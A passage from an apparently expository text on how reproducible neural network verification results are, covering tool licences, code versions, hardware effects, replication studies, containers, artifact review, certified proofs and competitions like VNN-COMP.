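| PyRAT | 3 | closed-source licence from CEA, its developer |
| CORA | 4 | MATLAB |
| NNV | 5 | MATLAB |
| nnenum | 6 | none (Gurobi optional) |
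| SobolBox | 7 | none |

Without any of these licences, a reader could rerun all of the results for the two lowest-placed tools but only part of the winner's, and could not fully rerun any other tool. University researchers can usually get Gurobi free and often have access to MATLAB, so the licences are mainly an obstacle for companies and independent auditors. If a tool is closed-source, an outsider with a copy can repeat a run but may be unable to trace a wrong verdict to a fault in the code.

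The entries for CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT each give a commit, which identifies one exact state of the code. This matters because a newer version is not always better. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) gives commits for the rival solvers and proof checkers in its experiments. For one of them, VeriPB, it used the 2023 competition version because the 2024 version was slightly slower on these problems. This was fair to VeriPB, but a reader who installs the latest version may get different times.

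The 2026 version of ESBMC solves fewer NeuroCodeBench instances than the 2024 version. *QNNVerifier* had predicted that its tool, which is built on ESBMC, would benefit automatically from every future improvement in ESBMC. A user who updates ESBMC may instead be unable to reproduce some of the published results.

### What changes on another machine

VNN-COMP rents its machines from Amazon, which could stop offering them. The oldest of the three types has a V100, a graphics processor from 2017. None of the seven ranked teams chose that type in 2025, so if Amazon withdrew it, this would not prevent anyone from rerunning that year's results on the original type of machine.

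König's results on MNIST networks with ReLUs make it possible to estimate how much a slower machine would matter. Each verifier had an hour per instance, and the published average times count every unsolved instance as a full hour. Subtracting those hours leaves the time spent on solved instances, which for VeriNet is about 93,000 seconds in total. At most about 50 of its solved instances can therefore have taken more than half an hour, and only those would time out on a machine half as fast. The same calculation for other verifiers gives:

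| Verifier | Solved (of 2,500) | Average time per solved instance | Most it could lose at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | about 1 s | 1 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 52 s | about 50 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 98 s | about 95 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 162 s | about 90 |

The number of solved instances should therefore change much less on a machine half as fast than the running times, which would double. With shorter time limits, such as those in VNN-COMP, a slowdown is more likely to cause timeouts. Rerunning the competition's scripts without its adjustment for start-up time could also cause more timeouts.

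The number of threads or amount of memory can change the results as well. König gave each CPU-based verifier one core and 3 gigabytes of memory, far less than Sena and colleagues had available. Verdicts can also depend on the machine, as the counterexamples from VNN-COMP 2025 showed.

### Studies that reran published verifiers

Most studies that rerun other groups' verifiers use new instances, so they test earlier conclusions rather than earlier numbers. König did not set out to check any published ranking, but the results allow a check of two. In the 2021 comparison on ACAS Xu, Neurify solved more instances than Marabou. In VNN-COMP 2021, α,β-CROWN came first and the team behind BaDNB, another verifier for graphics processors, came third. On König's networks with ReLUs, the same tools solved the following numbers of instances, out of 2,500 for each dataset:

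| Verifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

Each earlier ranking holds on one dataset and reverses on the other. Neurify did poorly on MNIST because it accepts images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the instances it failed to solve came from networks that use three. BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 must come mainly from finding violations, because it solved 504 more instances than α,β-CROWN, while the three verifiers that run on graphics processors together proved only 102 properties. The default settings may also have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since its developers tune it for the competition.

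Manino and colleagues aimed to reproduce earlier findings that software verifiers have trouble with neural network code. One earlier study had found that these tools could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10, and their own 2023 test had produced many wrong verdicts. Their tests of eight tools confirmed the difficulty with size, but wrong verdicts had become less common because developers had repaired their tools. The 2023 finding was partly out of date within a year, although nothing suggests that it was wrong.

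Giacobbe and colleagues tested a 7-bit quantized network that predicts maths scores for gender bias, and proved that the bias couldn't exceed 17 points. Baranowski and colleagues repeated the test on an 8-bit network they had trained themselves. They found a hypothetical person whose predicted score would be 11.5 points lower if that person were female instead of male, and proved that a difference of 11.75 points was impossible. The bias therefore appears in both networks, though its size differs. Lechner worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

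In the other case, balancing long sums had made the verifier of Giacobbe and colleagues much faster, but the result did not carry over to ESBMC. Sena and colleagues tried balanced and sequential sums on 156 flower and vowel problems and found very little difference in time. The verdicts were also the same, apart from one timeout with the balanced code. They explain that ESBMC simplifies and rearranges expressions before passing them to the solver, so the original order hardly matters. Both findings can be correct, and they suggest that the benefit of balancing depends on the rest of the tool.

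Some comparisons don't rerun the competing tool. Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports solving times 109 to 15,897 times shorter than those of an exact verifier for real-valued networks, but takes the data for that verifier from the verifier's own paper. Jia and Rinard's verifier also handles binarized networks instead of real-valued ones, so the ratios combine the effects of the method and the network, and perhaps also the machine. They support the claim that binarized networks can be much easier to verify, but they don't measure how much better one verifier is than the other.

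### Archives, containers and front ends

Archived tools let researchers repeat old experiments and run new ones on old versions. Manino and colleagues could test ESBMC versions going back to 2018 because SV-COMP's developers had archived their entries. Manino and colleagues' own benchmark consists of self-contained C files that include the network, the property and all required libraries, and it runs under BenchExec, as SV-COMP does. VNN-COMP requires each team to supply scripts that install the tool, obtain any licences and run the tool on a given instance. Its organisers publish the benchmarks and results on GitHub.

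A container goes further by packaging a program with the system libraries it was built for. ARCH-COMP is a competition for verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, including some with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Ladner, 2025) describes how the competition uses containers. Teams upload a Dockerfile, which lists the steps for building the container, and scripts for running the tool. An automated system runs all submissions on the same hardware and copies them and their results to a Git repository for later checks. Ladner hopes to extend the automated evaluation to every category of the competition.

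Containers can't supply a graphics processor or a commercial licence, and a Dockerfile that downloads packages stops working if one of them is no longer available. Storing the finished container avoids the download problem but takes more space.

DNNV is a common front end for verifiers with incompatible file formats. It takes an ONNX network and a property, translates both for the chosen verifier, and returns the result in a standard form. If the verifier reports a violation, DNNV checks the counterexample by running the network on it. König ran all five CPU-based verifiers through DNNV 0.4.8. But someone has to keep the front end up to date. Its version of VeriNet lagged behind the standalone tool, which may have affected the results. It also supported none of the three GPU-based verifiers, so König ran those separately and recorded the commit of each.

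Many verification conferences offer artifact review, in which a committee installs the authors' package and tries to reproduce the main results. A successful review shows that the software ran on someone else's computer around the time of publication, but not that it will still run five years later or that the authors chose suitable baselines. VNN-COMP 2025 introduced reviewed papers about tools and benchmarks, but the reviewers came from the competing teams.

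For properties that hold, a stored proof can make a rerun unnecessary. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* presents a solver that writes out its proofs and a separate checker whose code has been formally proved correct. The solver settled all 125 instances in which the property holds, and the checker confirmed 124 of them. A reader can check the proofs years later without the solver, its settings or the original machine. The checks also helped the developers find a bug in the solver that ordinary testing would probably have missed. Some proofs are impractical to check. A rival solver, RoundingSat, settled 123 of the same instances, but its checker confirmed only 67 within the time limit.

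### What a careful study costs

The experiments by Manino and colleagues took about 3,163 CPU hours. With a limit of 15 minutes per run, testing eight tools on 912 instances takes at most 1,824 hours, so the total must include further runs, such as those with added library code. König's experiments took 16 years of CPU time, about 44 times as much, plus a year on graphics processors. A university cluster can run the smaller study in a few days, but few groups would use 16 CPU years to check someone else's results.

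Some of the computing time needed to reproduce a comparison is hard to avoid, because the instances a verifier fails to solve often take the longest. A verifier can solve one instance in a second and run for an hour without solving another. Rerunning a random sample of instances would take much less time and would reveal large discrepancies, but not a difference of a few instances between two closely matched verifiers.

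### One setup a year

Competitions have arguably solved most of the reproducibility problem. They publish the instances, scripts and results, preserve the tools, and run everything on known machines. None of the four papers on quantized networks that Sena and colleagues cited had such support. A reader with the right licences and enough money can now rerun most of a VNN-COMP edition, and since 2026 has been able to do so on the organisers' evaluation platform.

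The opposing view is that each edition of the competition reproduces results for only one setup, with tuned tools, particular time limits and that year's scoring rules. The clearest evidence is NeuralSAT's fall from second place in 2025 to fourth in 2026 with what the reports list as the same code. The 2026 edition had new instances, new rivals and a stricter check of counterexamples. Both rankings may be repeatable, but neither would have predicted the other. König's CIFAR-10 results also support this view, since two tools swapped places with other networks and default settings.

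The first view is right about rerunning files, and the second is right about whether a conclusion extends beyond them. For quantized networks, even the first view has little support. VNN-COMP includes binarized networks and SV-COMP includes floating-point ones, but neither appears to have a benchmark of fixed-point networks on which ESBMC, QVIP and EQV could compete. A researcher comparing these three tools still has to collect the code, match the rounding rules and convert the networks by hand.
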